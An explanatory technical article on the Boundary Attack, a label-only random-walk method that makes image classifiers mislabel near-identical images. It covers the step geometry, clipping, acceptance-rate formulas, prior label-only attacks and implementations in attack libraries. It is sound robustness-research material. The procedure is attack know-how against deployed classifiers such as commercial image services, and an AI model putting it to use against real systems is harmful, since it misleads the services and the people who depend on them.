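# The Boundary Attack: finding adversarial images by a random walk that sees only the predicted label

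## What is the Boundary Attack, and what could attackers not do before it?

The Boundary Attack makes an image classifier mislabel an almost unchanged photograph when the attacker sees only the label the classifier returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced it. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the photograph, often random noise, and moves it towards the photograph in small random steps. After each step, the attacker sends the altered image to the classifier. If the label still differs from the photograph's, the attacker keeps the step; otherwise, the attacker undoes it and tries another. After many thousands of steps, the image looks like the photograph, but the classifier still mislabels it.

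### Images, labels and boundaries

To a classifier, an image is a list of n numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. For a grey 28 by 28 pixel image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, n is 784. For a 32 by 32 colour image, n is 3,072. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories), n is 150,528. We can treat each image as a point in a space of n dimensions. The classifier uses the n numbers to compute a score for each possible class, and the class with the highest score is the label. The label gives much less information than the scores. For example, if the score for "cat" falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the label stays the same.

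The distance between two images here means the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points, which mathematicians call the L2 or Euclidean distance. With o for the original image and x for an altered version, the perturbation is the difference x − o, and its length is

$$d = \lVert x - o \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - o_i)^2}.$$

This distance is a convenient but imperfect proxy for how visible a change is. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance, even though nobody would notice the shift.

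Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible perturbation can make a deep network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation can fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The definition has changed little since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation and produces a wrong output. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after a change too faint to see (reprinted in Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

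The predicted label changes from "panda" to "gibbon" somewhere between the original image and the adversarial one. The surface in image space where the label changes is the decision boundary, and the smallest adversarial perturbation is the shortest way from o across it. The attacker tries to make d as small as possible while keeping x on the far side. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while in a targeted attack the classifier must return one particular wrong label. In *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) give the example of a picture of a bagel, where an untargeted attacker succeeds once the classifier stops labelling it "bagel", but an attacker whose target is "piano" must get the label "piano".

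Brendel and colleagues use the word "adversarial" more loosely than this history suggests. They call an image adversarial if it meets whatever criterion the attacker has set, even if a person would see no mistake. In an attack on a photograph of a cat, for example, random noise counts as adversarial if the classifier calls it anything other than "cat", even though noise has no correct label.

### Four kinds of attack

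Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by the information that the attacker uses. Most attacks in 2017 were gradient-based: the attacker holds the whole network, weights included, and computes how the network's error would change with each of the n input values. Three of these attacks serve as the yardsticks for the Boundary Attack. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. DeepFool pretends that the network is linear around the current image, works out which class boundary would then be nearest, steps there, and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner attack hands the problem to an optimiser, which minimises

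$$\lVert x - o \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot g(x),$$

where g(x) is the margin by which the original class still outscores its best rival, and zero once it no longer does. The constant c sets how much a successful flip is worth against a larger perturbation. Li and colleagues count Carlini-Wagner among the strongest attacks known when they wrote, so it is a demanding comparison. All three fail if the defender hides the gradient, for example by building in components through which one cannot differentiate, and this kind of defence (gradient masking) leaves the decision boundary more or less where it was.

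Score-based attackers don't need access to the network's internals, but they do need its scores. They change the input slightly, see how the scores change, and use this to estimate the gradient numerically. A defender can ruin the estimate by adding randomness to the network, or by training it so that its scores hardly change near each training image.

In a transfer-based attack, the attacker trains a substitute network on data similar to the target's, runs a gradient-based attack on the substitute, and only then tries the resulting images on the target. This relies on the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that a perturbation made for one network often fools others. Using several substitutes at once can raise the success rate to 100% in some settings. But the attacker needs the target's training data or something close to it, and defenders had found a way to resist these attacks too. A network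 trained partly on adversarial examples from a group of other networks withstood nearly every attack in a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle.

In a decision-based attack, which later writers also call a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the model's final answer. Brendel and colleagues gave three reasons to study such attacks. The first is that deployed systems rarely expose scores. This is plausible, though Clarifai, the commercial service whose brand and celebrity models they attacked, did return confidence scores for the classes it identified. They withheld these scores from their algorithm. The second reason is that the attacker needs neither a substitute network nor data like the target's to train one. The third is that these attacks help test whether a network is robust. A simple trick can defeat a weak attack and make a network look robust when it isn't, and this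 had already happened several times. Hiding the gradient is one such trick, and it doesn't stop an attack that never uses gradients.

### What attackers could do with labels alone

Attacks that used only labels existed before 2017. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a spammer who can send messages to a filter and see which ones get through. The filter is linear: it multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Its decision boundary is therefore a flat plane determined by the weights and the threshold. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes the blocked one into the other a feature at a time until the verdict flips. This takes at most n queries, where n is the number of features, and the last feature changed must be one that affects the verdict. A binary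 search on that feature yields a message right beside the boundary. Starting from this message, the spammer measures how far each other feature must move to flip the verdict again, which gives the ratio of its weight to the first feature's weight.

None of this works on a deep network, because its decision boundary bends. Weights measured at one point describe the boundary only near that point.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, relaxed the requirement that the boundary be flat. They required only that one of the two classes be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of the class stays inside it. If several points belong to a convex class, so does everything between them. This lets the attacker infer the labels of points it has not queried. When the attacker's target class is convex, their method comes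 within any chosen factor of the smallest possible change after roughly n⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic terms, where n is the number of inputs. That is about 3 × 10¹⁴ queries for a digit with 784 inputs and nearly 10²⁶ for a photograph with 150,528.

When the class to escape from is the convex one, the outlook is worse. For L2 distance, Nelson and colleagues prove that any algorithm that guarantees a result within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum needs, in the worst case, at least

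$$\left( \frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2 - 1} \right)^{(n-2)/2}$$

queries. Put in ε = 1, so that the attacker is content with twice the minimum, and n = 784, and the formula gives more than 10⁴⁸. A broader family of classifiers that includes these can be no easier, so nobody should expect a method that guarantees near-minimal L2 perturbations against arbitrary classifiers from labels alone. The Boundary Attack does not contradict the theorem, because Brendel and colleagues promise no such thing. They give up the guarantee and test by experiment how close the walk comes.

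Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) turned the transfer attack into a label-only one in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* by using the target to label the substitute's training data. Their attacker collects a small set of images, say 100 digits drawn by hand on a trackpad, asks the target for the labels, and trains a substitute on them. The attacker then makes a copy of each image, shifted a little in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, adds the copies to the set with labels from the target, and retrains. Each round doubles the set, so it holds 6,400 images after six rounds. Substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing. Finally, the attacker runs FGSM on the finished substitute to produce the adversarial images.

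They tried this on a digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind's online service, which returned only labels. The classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial images when the attacker started from 150 MNIST digits, and 78.72% when the attacker started from hand-drawn digits. The substitutes were only 81% and 67% accurate, which suggests that an attacker needs only a rough copy of the boundary. However, the perturbations were fairly large, since each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

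As of 2017, nobody had shown the method working on ImageNet, but the evidence did not clearly show that it fails there. Brendel and colleagues attribute the weakness to variety within a class. Handwritten sevens look much alike, so a hundred or so examples cover most of the variation, whereas photographs of dogs differ much more. Input size alone does not seem to be the obstacle. Papernot and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier with 3,072 inputs, the same number as for colour images in CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs), and between 64% and 69% of their adversarial signs fooled it. But traffic signs are standardised, so this result does not count against the explanation from variety.

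The crudest label-only attack needs no substitute model. The attacker picks a random direction and moves away from the original image along it until the label changes. This works on any classifier, but the perturbations are huge. A rough calculation shows why, if we treat the boundary as a flat plane at distance m from the original image. In n dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the plane, so only about 1/√n of each step goes directly towards or away from it. An attacker who happens to head towards the plane therefore travels about m√n before crossing it. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, that is about 388 times the shortest distance. This estimate is not from the paper, but it agrees with Brendel and colleagues' remark that such searches end orders of magnitude further from the original image than ordinary attacks do.

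### Starting from the wrong side

The Boundary Attack makes two assumptions, much like those Lowd and Meek had made for spam. The attacker can submit any input and see the predicted label, and the attacker knows at least one adversarial image, however far it is from the original. The second assumption is easy to satisfy. For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws every pixel at random between 0 and 255 and tries again if the classifier returns the original label. For a targeted attack, the attacker can start from any image that the classifier already puts in the target class.

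Unrestricted access to queries is the more demanding assumption. Nelson and colleagues worried that a spammer can send only real emails and cannot easily construct one that matches a chosen point in feature space. An image service that accepts uploads removes most of that difficulty, since the pixels are the input. Quotas, fees and defenders who notice the traffic remain obstacles, and Papernot and colleagues cited all three as reasons to keep the number of queries low. Brendel and colleagues mention autonomous cars as a typical system that reveals only its decisions. An attacker who could feed images straight into the car's computer would meet their assumptions, but one who could only place a doctored sign by the road would not.

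Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks, the paper that introduced the Boundary Attack, most emphasizes that the attack starts with a perturbation that is far too large and shrinks it. FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner start at the original image and enlarge the perturbation until the label flips. An attacker who sees only labels can't make progress from the original image, because every small change returns the same label and good steps look the same as bad ones. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker can measure the distance between the original and altered images without querying the classifier, and needs the classifier only to check whether the label is still wrong.

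Brendel and colleagues write that this inverts the logic of essentially all previous adversarial attacks. That seems right for attacks on neural networks, but older work on evading spam filters contains the idea. For filters whose features are all yes-or-no, Lowd and Meek start from a message that gets through and remove its differences from the ideal spam, or replace two differences with one, as long as the filter still passes it. The n⁵ method of Nelson and colleagues even uses a random walk inside the class that the attacker wants to reach, under a distance limit that tightens as the search succeeds. Both methods come with proofs, but these hold only for linear or convex classifiers. The Boundary Attack has no proof, and it can be run on any classifier that returns a label.

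## How does one step of the attack work?

In one step of the Boundary Attack, the attacker moves the current image x sideways in a random direction, so that it stays at the same distance from the original image o, and then moves it slightly closer to o. Brendel and colleagues write the attack as a loop of a few lines and explain the details separately. Put together, the procedure is:

1. Find a starting image x that is already adversarial.
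2. Measure the distance d from x to o.
3. Draw a random number for each of the n input values.
4. Use these numbers to move x sideways by δ times d, and pull the result back to distance d from o. This is the orthogonal step.
5. Move the result straight towards o by ε times d. This is the source step.
6. Send the new image to the classifier and check whether it is adversarial.
7. If it is, make it the new x. If not, keep the old x.
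8. Adjust δ and ε according to how often recent proposals succeeded, and return to 2. Stop when ε has shrunk to almost nothing or the queries run out.

Since δ and ε are fractions of the current distance, the steps get shorter as the image approaches o. Both are small. In Foolbox, the software library of attacks that contains the reference implementation, both start at 0.01, according to its *Decision-based attacks*.

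The minimal loop uses one query per step. The fuller description by Brendel and colleagues uses up to two. The attacker queries the classifier after the sideways move and, if the image is still adversarial, again after the source step. The extra query shows which move failed, which helps in adjusting δ and ε. If the sideways move fails, the attacker can usually skip the source step without losing anything. When the boundary is flat, an image that has crossed to o's side stays on that side as it moves towards o. Brendel and colleagues don't say whether the attacker keeps a successful sideways move if the source step after it fails. In the minimal loop, the attacker keeps or discards the whole proposal.

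### The starting image

Random noise is far from any photograph. If the original were a plain mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, uniform noise would differ from it by about 74 brightness levels per value, and the distance d would be about 28,600. For a photograph with bright and dark areas, d would be larger.

An attacker can begin closer than this. By default, Foolbox blends the original image with increasing amounts of noise, trying up to 1,000 levels, until the classifier misclassifies the result. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), which adapts the Boundary Attack to use gradients, begins with a binary search along the line between the starting image and the original, repeatedly halving the stretch that contains the boundary. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

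The original Boundary Attack doesn't include this search, and the attacker doesn't need to know where the boundary is. Deep inside the adversarial region, nearly every proposal succeeds, and each success brings the image closer to o. With ε at 0.01, about 69 successful steps halve the distance. Eventually the image comes so close to the boundary that many proposals cross it. From then on the image moves along the boundary, because every proposal leads towards o and the attacker keeps only those that stay on the adversarial side.

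### What a proposal has to satisfy

Let η be the total change in one step, so that the proposal is x + η. Brendel and colleagues set three constraints on η. Every pixel value must stay in the valid range:

$$0 \le x_i + \eta_i \le 255 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The change must have length δ times the current distance:

$$\lVert \eta \rVert_2 = \delta \, d(o, x).$$

And it must reduce the distance by the fraction ε:

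$$d(o, x) - d(o, x + \eta) = \epsilon \, d(o, x).$$

The paper's minimal loop defines d as the squared distance, but the constraints make sense only if d is a length. For example, if the distance to o is 10 and δ is 0.1, the step should have length 1. Using the squared distance would give a step of length 10, the full distance to o. The loop itself still works with the squared distance, because the image with the smallest distance also has the smallest squared distance. Here d always means the length.

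Within these constraints, Brendel and colleagues want to draw the change from a maximum entropy distribution, which here means that every allowed change is equally likely.

Without the pixel limits, drawing from this distribution would be easy. The proposal has to lie on a sphere of radius δd around x and also on a sphere of radius (1 − ε)d around o. In three dimensions, two such spheres meet in a circle, and in n dimensions in the equivalent of one. To pick a point on it, the attacker would choose a random direction at right angles to the line from x to o, then move from x a fixed distance along the line and a fixed distance in the random direction.

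Brendel and colleagues say only that sampling is difficult in practice. The pixel limits are probably the reason, because photographs often contain values of exactly 0 or 255. Suppose 100 input values sit at a limit in both x and o. A random sideways move pushes each of them out of range with probability one half, so only about one move in 10³⁰ would keep all 100 in range. An attacker who drew moves at random and discarded the invalid ones would almost never find a valid move.

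The attack therefore uses an approximation. It draws random noise, scales and clips it, projects the result onto the sphere of radius d around o, and then takes a small step towards o. The result still meets the pixel limits and the required reduction in distance. The constraint on the length of the change holds only approximately, and only when n is large and δ and ε are small.

### From random noise to a proposal

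The perturbation r = x − o has length d, and u = r/d is the direction from o to x. The attacker first draws a vector z of n independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so z is equally likely to point in any direction.

Part of z points along the line through o and x. The attacker removes this part, so that what is left is at right angles to the line:

$$z_\perp = z - (z \cdot u)\,u, \qquad z \cdot u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i u_i.$$

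Then the attacker scales the remainder to length δd:

$$w = \delta d \, \frac{z_\perp}{\lVert z_\perp \rVert_2}.$$

Adding w to x takes the image slightly too far from o. Since r and w are at right angles, Pythagoras gives the new distance:

$$\lVert r + w \rVert_2 = \sqrt{d^2 + \delta^2 d^2} = d\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}.$$

To return to distance d, the attacker divides the offset r + w by √(1 + δ²). This is the usual way to project a point onto a sphere: as ESIEE's *Hypersphere* shows, the nearest point on the sphere lies in the same direction from the centre, so one only has to rescale the offset to the length of the radius. The sideways move therefore ends at

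$$s = o + \frac{r + w}{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}}.$$

For the source step, the attacker shrinks the offset by the factor 1 − ε:

$$x' = o + (1 - \epsilon)\,\frac{r + w}{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}}.$$

The proposal x′ is at distance (1 − ε)d from o. The sideways move rotates the direction from o to the image by about 5.7 degrees when δ = 0.1 and about 0.6 degrees when δ = 0.01.

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes the orthogonal step the same way and notes that it makes every sideways direction equally likely. Wiyatno and colleagues' version of the attack does not remove the part of the noise along u. It adds the scaled noise directly to x and projects the result onto the sphere. This makes almost no difference for a photograph with 150,528 inputs, because only about 1/388 of the noise's length lies along any given line, but it would matter a lot with three inputs.

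The sideways move and the source step are almost at right angles, so for small steps the whole change has a length of about d√(δ² + ε²). This is close to the required δd only if ε is much smaller than δ. With Foolbox's initial values of 0.01 for both, the change is about 1.41 times as long as the constraint allows. Following the constraints exactly with these values would leave no sideways movement, because a change of length 0.01d can bring the image 0.01d closer to o only by going straight towards it. Foolbox avoids the problem by treating δ as the size of the sideways move alone, and δ has that meaning here.

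Each step changes each pixel very little. If the attack starts from noise at d = 28,600, a sideways move with δ = 0.01 has length 286, which is about 0.74 of a brightness level per input value. Once d has fallen a hundredfold, the same δ changes each value by less than a hundredth of a level. The attacker then needs a classifier that accepts fractional values, because an ordinary image file stores whole numbers and rounding would leave nearly every value unchanged.

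### Keeping the pixels in range

The sideways move can push some pixel values below 0 or above 255. The attacker clips these to 0 or 255, whichever is nearer. Clipping never takes the image further from o, because every value of o is between 0 and 255. For example, if a pixel value is 100 in o and the sideways move raises it from 250 to 260 in the current image, clipping lowers it to 255, so the difference from o falls from 160 to 155.

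After clipping, the image is at some distance d′ from o, where d′ is at most d. The sideways move has therefore already brought the image closer, although its purpose was to keep the distance the same. If the attacker then took the full source step, the image would move further towards o than ε allows for, and would be more likely to cross the boundary. The code in ARES, another library of attacks, corrects for this by subtracting what clipping has already gained. It moves the clipped image s the following fraction of the way to o:

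$$\ell = \frac{\max(0,\; \epsilon d + d' - d)}{d'}.$$

The gain from clipping is d − d′ and the planned gain is εd, so the numerator is whatever remains to be gained. If clipping has already achieved more than the planned gain, the numerator is zero and there is no source step. The new distance is therefore

$$d(o, x') = \min\big(d',\; (1 - \epsilon)d\big).$$

For example, if d = 10 and ε = 0.02, the target distance is 9.8. If clipping has reduced the distance to 9.9, the source step covers the remaining 0.1. If clipping has reduced it to 9.7, the source step leaves the image unchanged. ARES clips again after the source step, but this only corrects rounding errors, because every point on the line between two valid images is also valid.

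The ARES code is reliable for this formula but not for the rest of the attack. It fixes the sideways move at half the distance to o, so the orthogonal step size that it is supposed to adapt has no effect on the proposals. It also computes a matrix product where the projection needs the single number z · u.

Wiyatno and colleagues clip in the same way but always take the full source step, which leaves the image at distance (1 − ε)d′. They also draw several proposals from the same x and keep the adversarial one closest to o. Without clipping, all the proposals would be equally close to o, so this rule picks the one that clipping moved the most. Foolbox also allows several proposals per iteration, up to 25 by default.

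### An example in three coordinates

Suppose that an image has only three input values, a, b and c, with no limits on their size. The original image is o = (0, 0, 0), and the classifier's label is wrong whenever

$$0.8a + 0.6b \ge 8.$$

The current image is x = (10, 0, 0), at distance 10 from o. Its value on the left-hand side is 8, so it is adversarial but lies on the boundary. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the sideways move has length 1 and the source step has length 0.2.

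If the sideways direction is (0, 1, 0), the move leads to (10, 1, 0), which is 10.050 from o. Dividing by √1.01 gives (9.950, 0.995, 0), which is back at distance 10. Multiplying by 0.98 gives (9.751, 0.975, 0), at distance 9.8. The value there is 0.8 × 9.751 + 0.6 × 0.975 = 8.39, which is above 8, so the attacker keeps the image. The table compares this direction with two others.

| Sideways direction | Value after the sideways move | Proposal | Value of the proposal | Result |
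|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 8.56 | (9.751, 0.975, 0) | 8.39 | kept |
| (0, −1, 0) | 7.36 | (9.751, −0.975, 0) | 7.22 | discarded |
| (0, 0, 1) | 7.96 | (9.751, 0, 0.975) | 7.80 | discarded |

The direction (0, −1, 0) fails because it leads straight back across the boundary. The direction (0, 0, 1) also fails, even though c plays no part in the classifier's decision, because the image moves along a sphere around o. As c grows, a has to shrink to keep the image's distance from o the same, and x is so close to the boundary that this takes the image back across it. About 39% of the possible sideways directions succeed from this x.

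The successful step moves the image far enough inside the adversarial region that the attacker can now keep a move that failed a step earlier. From (9.751, 0.975, 0), the direction (0, 0, 1) leads to (9.509, 0.951, 0.956), where the value is 8.18 and the distance from o is 9.604, closer than before. But the change in c doesn't help in the long run, because c is zero at the adversarial point closest to o, which is (6.4, 4.8, 0) at distance 8. Later steps have to bring c back down.

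The example also shows why ε has to shrink during the attack. Each successful step multiplies the distance by 0.98. After eleven, the distance would be 8.007, and a twelfth would reduce it to 7.85. No adversarial image is that close, so every further proposal would fail unless the attacker reduced ε.

### The criterion is a replaceable part

The attack uses the classifier only to check whether an image is adversarial, so the attacker can replace this test without changing anything else. The options Brendel and colleagues list include the untargeted and targeted tests and top-k misclassification, which requires that the original label not be among the k labels the classifier ranks highest.

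The targeted and top-k tests are stricter than misclassification, since any image that meets one of them is also misclassified. The closest image that meets either test is therefore at least as far from o as the closest misclassified image. For the commercial Clarifai models, Brendel and colleagues considered only the name with the highest confidence, and the attack succeeded if the service returned a different brand or celebrity, or none.

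The criterion can also be a threshold on a confidence score, such as requiring the score for "cat" to be below 0.1. The attacker then needs the score rather than just the label, but the walk still uses only whether each image meets the criterion.

The test doesn't have to be differentiable. In speech recognition, for example, success can be measured by the word error rate, which compares the transcript with what the speaker said. A slight change to the recording usually leaves the transcript, and so the error rate, unchanged, which gives a gradient-based attacker no gradient to follow. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attack called Houdini that solves this problem with a smooth substitute for the error rate. With the Boundary Attack, the attacker could just check whether at least half the words are wrong. Brendel and colleagues tested only images, so their paper doesn't show how well this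 would work on speech.

The attacker must start with an image that already meets the criterion. This is easy for misclassification, but to make a face recognition system return a particular person's name, the attacker would normally need a photograph of that person.

The measure of distance is harder to replace. The division by √(1 + δ²) comes from the Pythagorean theorem, which applies to straight-line (L2) distance. If the attacker wanted to limit the largest change to any single pixel instead, the images at a fixed distance from o would form a cube, and the formula would no longer return the image to the right distance. The ARES code stops with an error if the user chooses any measure other than L2.

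### Is it rejection sampling?

Brendel and colleagues describe their method as rejection sampling, and Wiyatno and colleagues and Li and colleagues repeat the term. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks that don't use a model's internals, also repeats it but lists the Boundary Attack under random search methods, which is a better description.

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw samples from a distribution p that is hard to draw from directly. One draws a candidate y from an easier distribution q and keeps it with probability

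$$\frac{p(y)}{M\,q(y)},$$

where M is a constant large enough that this never exceeds 1. The candidates that one keeps are independent of each other and follow p exactly.

Parts of the Boundary Attack are rejection sampling. If the attacker redraws uniform random noise until the classifier gets it wrong, the result is an exact sample from the uniform distribution over all adversarial images. Similarly, if the attacker keeps proposing from the same x, with δ and ε fixed, the first success is an exact sample from the proposal distribution restricted to adversarial images.

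The walk as a whole is not rejection sampling. Each successful image becomes the starting point for the next proposals, so the images are not independent. More importantly, there is no target distribution p, because the attacker only wants one adversarial image, as close as possible to the original image o.

Every successful step of the Boundary Attack reduces the distance to the original image by at least the fraction ε, so the walk can never return to an image it has left. This distinguishes it from a Metropolis chain, which also moves by random proposals but sometimes accepts a move to a less probable point, with a probability equal to the ratio of the two points' probabilities. Because a Metropolis chain can go back, in the long run it visits every region as often as the target distribution requires.

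This makes the attack a greedy random search, in which the attacker makes random changes and keeps only improvements. Every proposal that is still adversarial is an improvement by construction, whereas most searches of this kind require evaluating each change to find out whether it is one.

The name "rejection sampling" matters because the statistical method guarantees exact samples, whereas a random walk of this kind, as Li and colleagues point out, is not guaranteed to converge. The search is also greedy, so if the adversarial region has several separate parts, the walk may settle in one that doesn't contain the closest adversarial image. The attacker never accepts a step away from the original image o, so the walk can leave that part only if a single proposal lands in another.

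## How can labels alone steer the search?

Labels can steer the search because the label changes abruptly at the decision boundary, and the attacker can stay close enough to the boundary to notice. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write the difference between scores and labels as a formula. For any image y, let F_c(y) be the network's score for class c, and let c* be the original image's label. In an untargeted attack, the margin is

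$$S(y) = \max_{c \neq c^*} F_c(y) - F_{c^*}(y).$$

The margin S is positive on the adversarial side, negative on the other side and zero on the boundary. It varies smoothly, so an attacker who sees the scores can tell whether any small change to the image raises or lowers it. An attacker who sees only labels learns whether S is positive, and so sees no change until S crosses zero. If a change moves S from −0.01 to 0.01, the label flips, and the attacker knows that the boundary lies between the last two images.

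### One bit per query

Every query in the Boundary Attack answers the same question: is this image on the adversarial side? A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the probability of a yes is p, the average information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p).$$

If the attacker expects a proposed image to be adversarial with probability p, learning whether it is gives an average of 1 bit of information when p is one half, about 0.19 bits when p is 3%, and none when the attacker could have predicted the answer with certainty.

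Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, apply this argument to attackers who are heavily penalized for every query that returns the original label. They expect half of random probes near a flat boundary to return that label, which gives the attacker one bit per query, or two bits per failed query. The Boundary Attack fell short of this in their test on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier. It needed a median of 4,555 queries to come within distance 10 of the original image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and 84% of those queries returned the original label. At that failure rate, a query yields at most 0.63 bits on average.

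### How close is close enough?

Deep inside the adversarial region, almost every probe returns an adversarial label, so the attacker learns almost nothing about where the boundary is. Suppose the boundary is flat and the current image lies a distance m inside it. The attacker tries a random move of length ρ. In n dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along any fixed direction is roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, because the n squared components add up to 1 and none is favoured over the others. The move therefore crosses the boundary with probability

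$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}\,\frac{m}{\rho}\right),$$

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, an image that lies inside the boundary by only 1% of the length of the move would cross it about once in 19,000 tries. Chen and colleagues derive a bound of the same form, and they return to the boundary by binary search before each round of probes.

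The Boundary Attack has no binary search and relies on its source steps to bring the image to the boundary. Both methods use queries. *Triangle Attack* (2021) tested whether returning to the boundary in every iteration helps a different label-only attack with a fixed number of queries. The success rate fell steadily as the attack used more of its queries on the search, most clearly when only small perturbations counted as success. That attack builds its candidates from triangles rather than random noise, so the result may not carry over to a random walk.

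### How the successes add up to a direction

Let α be the boundary angle, which is the angle between the line from o to x and the perpendicular to the boundary. Let ν be the unit vector along that perpendicular, pointing into the adversarial region, and let u again be the direction from o to x. We can split ν into a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

$$\nu = \cos\alpha \; u + \sin\alpha \; v.$$

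The attacker doesn't know v, the sideways direction that leads most directly away from the boundary. In the example with three coordinates, u is (1, 0, 0), ν is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and v is (0, 1, 0), the sideways direction that succeeded.

Now let t be a random sideways direction of length 1, and let T = t · v be its component along v. T is as likely to be negative as positive, so random moves on their own lead nowhere on average. But suppose the attacker keeps only the moves with T above zero. The average of T among these is

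$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or about 0.002 for a photograph. A successful move thus covers, on average, only 0.2% of its length in the useful direction. The rest goes in directions that make no difference to the label. Over many successful moves, however, the useful parts accumulate because they all have the same sign, while the other parts point in random directions and largely cancel. The walk drifts along v although the attacker never computes v. Each bit of drift takes the image further inside the adversarial region, and the source steps use up the extra room to move closer to the original.

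The factor 1/√n is also why an attacker who moves from the original image in a random direction has to go about √n times the shortest distance to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives this result for boundaries that are flat enough. Close to the boundary, a tiny component of a tiny move can determine the label, so the attacker gets feedback from every query.

### How likely is a proposal to succeed?

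Brendel and colleagues give no formula for the acceptance rate, but we can derive one if we treat the boundary near x as a plane that passes through x. This is the flat-boundary calculation. The plane is at distance d cos α from o, so an image y is adversarial if

$$(y - o)\cdot\nu \;\ge\; d\cos\alpha.$$

The proposal is x′ = o + (1 − ε)(r + w)/√(1 + δ²), where r = d u is the current perturbation and w = δd t is the sideways move. Since t is at right angles to u, its component along ν is T sin α. This gives

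$$(x' - o)\cdot\nu = d\,(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\cos\alpha + \delta\, T \sin\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}.$$

The proposal succeeds if this is at least d cos α. Solving for T gives

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\delta\tan\alpha}\left(\frac{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}{1-\epsilon} - 1\right) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\tan\alpha}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2}\right),$$

where the approximation holds for small steps, because √(1 + δ²) is then about 1 + δ²/2 and 1/(1 − ε) is about 1 + ε. Since T is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, the probability of success is

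$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\tan\alpha}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2}\right)\right).$$

The source step brings the image closer to the boundary by about εd cos α, and the sideways move must offset this by moving the image δd T sin α away from the boundary. The ratio of the two step sizes, ε/δ, therefore measures how much distance each sideways move must recover relative to its size.

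The term δ/2 appears even without a source step. The sideways move follows a sphere around the original o to keep the distance constant, which pulls the image towards o by about δ²d/2. This is why the direction (0, 0, 1) failed in the three-coordinate example, even though the third coordinate had no effect on the classifier.

The angle appears as tan α because it determines both how much distance from the boundary a sideways move can gain and how much a source step loses. When α is large, the line to the original runs almost parallel to the boundary, so a source step loses little and a sideways move can gain a lot. When α is small, the reverse holds. The factor √n appears because a random direction has a smaller component along v when there are more inputs.

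In the three-coordinate example, with δ = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and tan α = 0.75, the exact condition is T ≥ 0.34, which about 39% of sideways directions meet. The final formula gives only 28% because the normal approximation is poor with three inputs, but the error is negligible with thousands.

### What the formula implies

If ε is zero and δ is tiny, the formula gives one half, which matches the roughly 50% that Brendel and colleagues expect for the orthogonal step when the boundary is approximately linear. They treat a much lower rate as a sign that the step is too large for the boundary to look flat. But even on a perfectly flat boundary, the formula gives less than one half unless δ is small compared with 2 tan α/√n.

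When tan α is 10, the current image is about ten times as far from the original as the plane is, and the orthogonal step alone succeeds about 42% of the time for a photograph with 150,528 inputs and δ = 0.01. When tan α is 1, the image is only 1.4 times as far from the original as the plane is, and the same step succeeds about 3% of the time. A low acceptance rate can therefore mean either that the boundary bends or that the image is already near the closest adversarial point.

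With no source step, the probability of success depends on δ and α only through δ/tan α. At tan α = 1, the attacker can bring it back to 42% by reducing δ tenfold to 0.001. The probability also depends on the number of inputs, n. For an MNIST digit, with n = 784, the orthogonal step with δ = 0.01 would still succeed about 44% of the time at tan α = 1.

The source step is much more demanding. If ε and δ are both 0.01, as at the start of an attack in Foolbox, ε/δ is 1 and δ/2 is only 0.005. On the boundary at tan α = 10, a photograph would need a T about 39 standard deviations above its mean, which in practice will never happen. The attacker can use such a large ε only while the image is well inside the adversarial region. Near the boundary, ε has to be a small fraction of δ.

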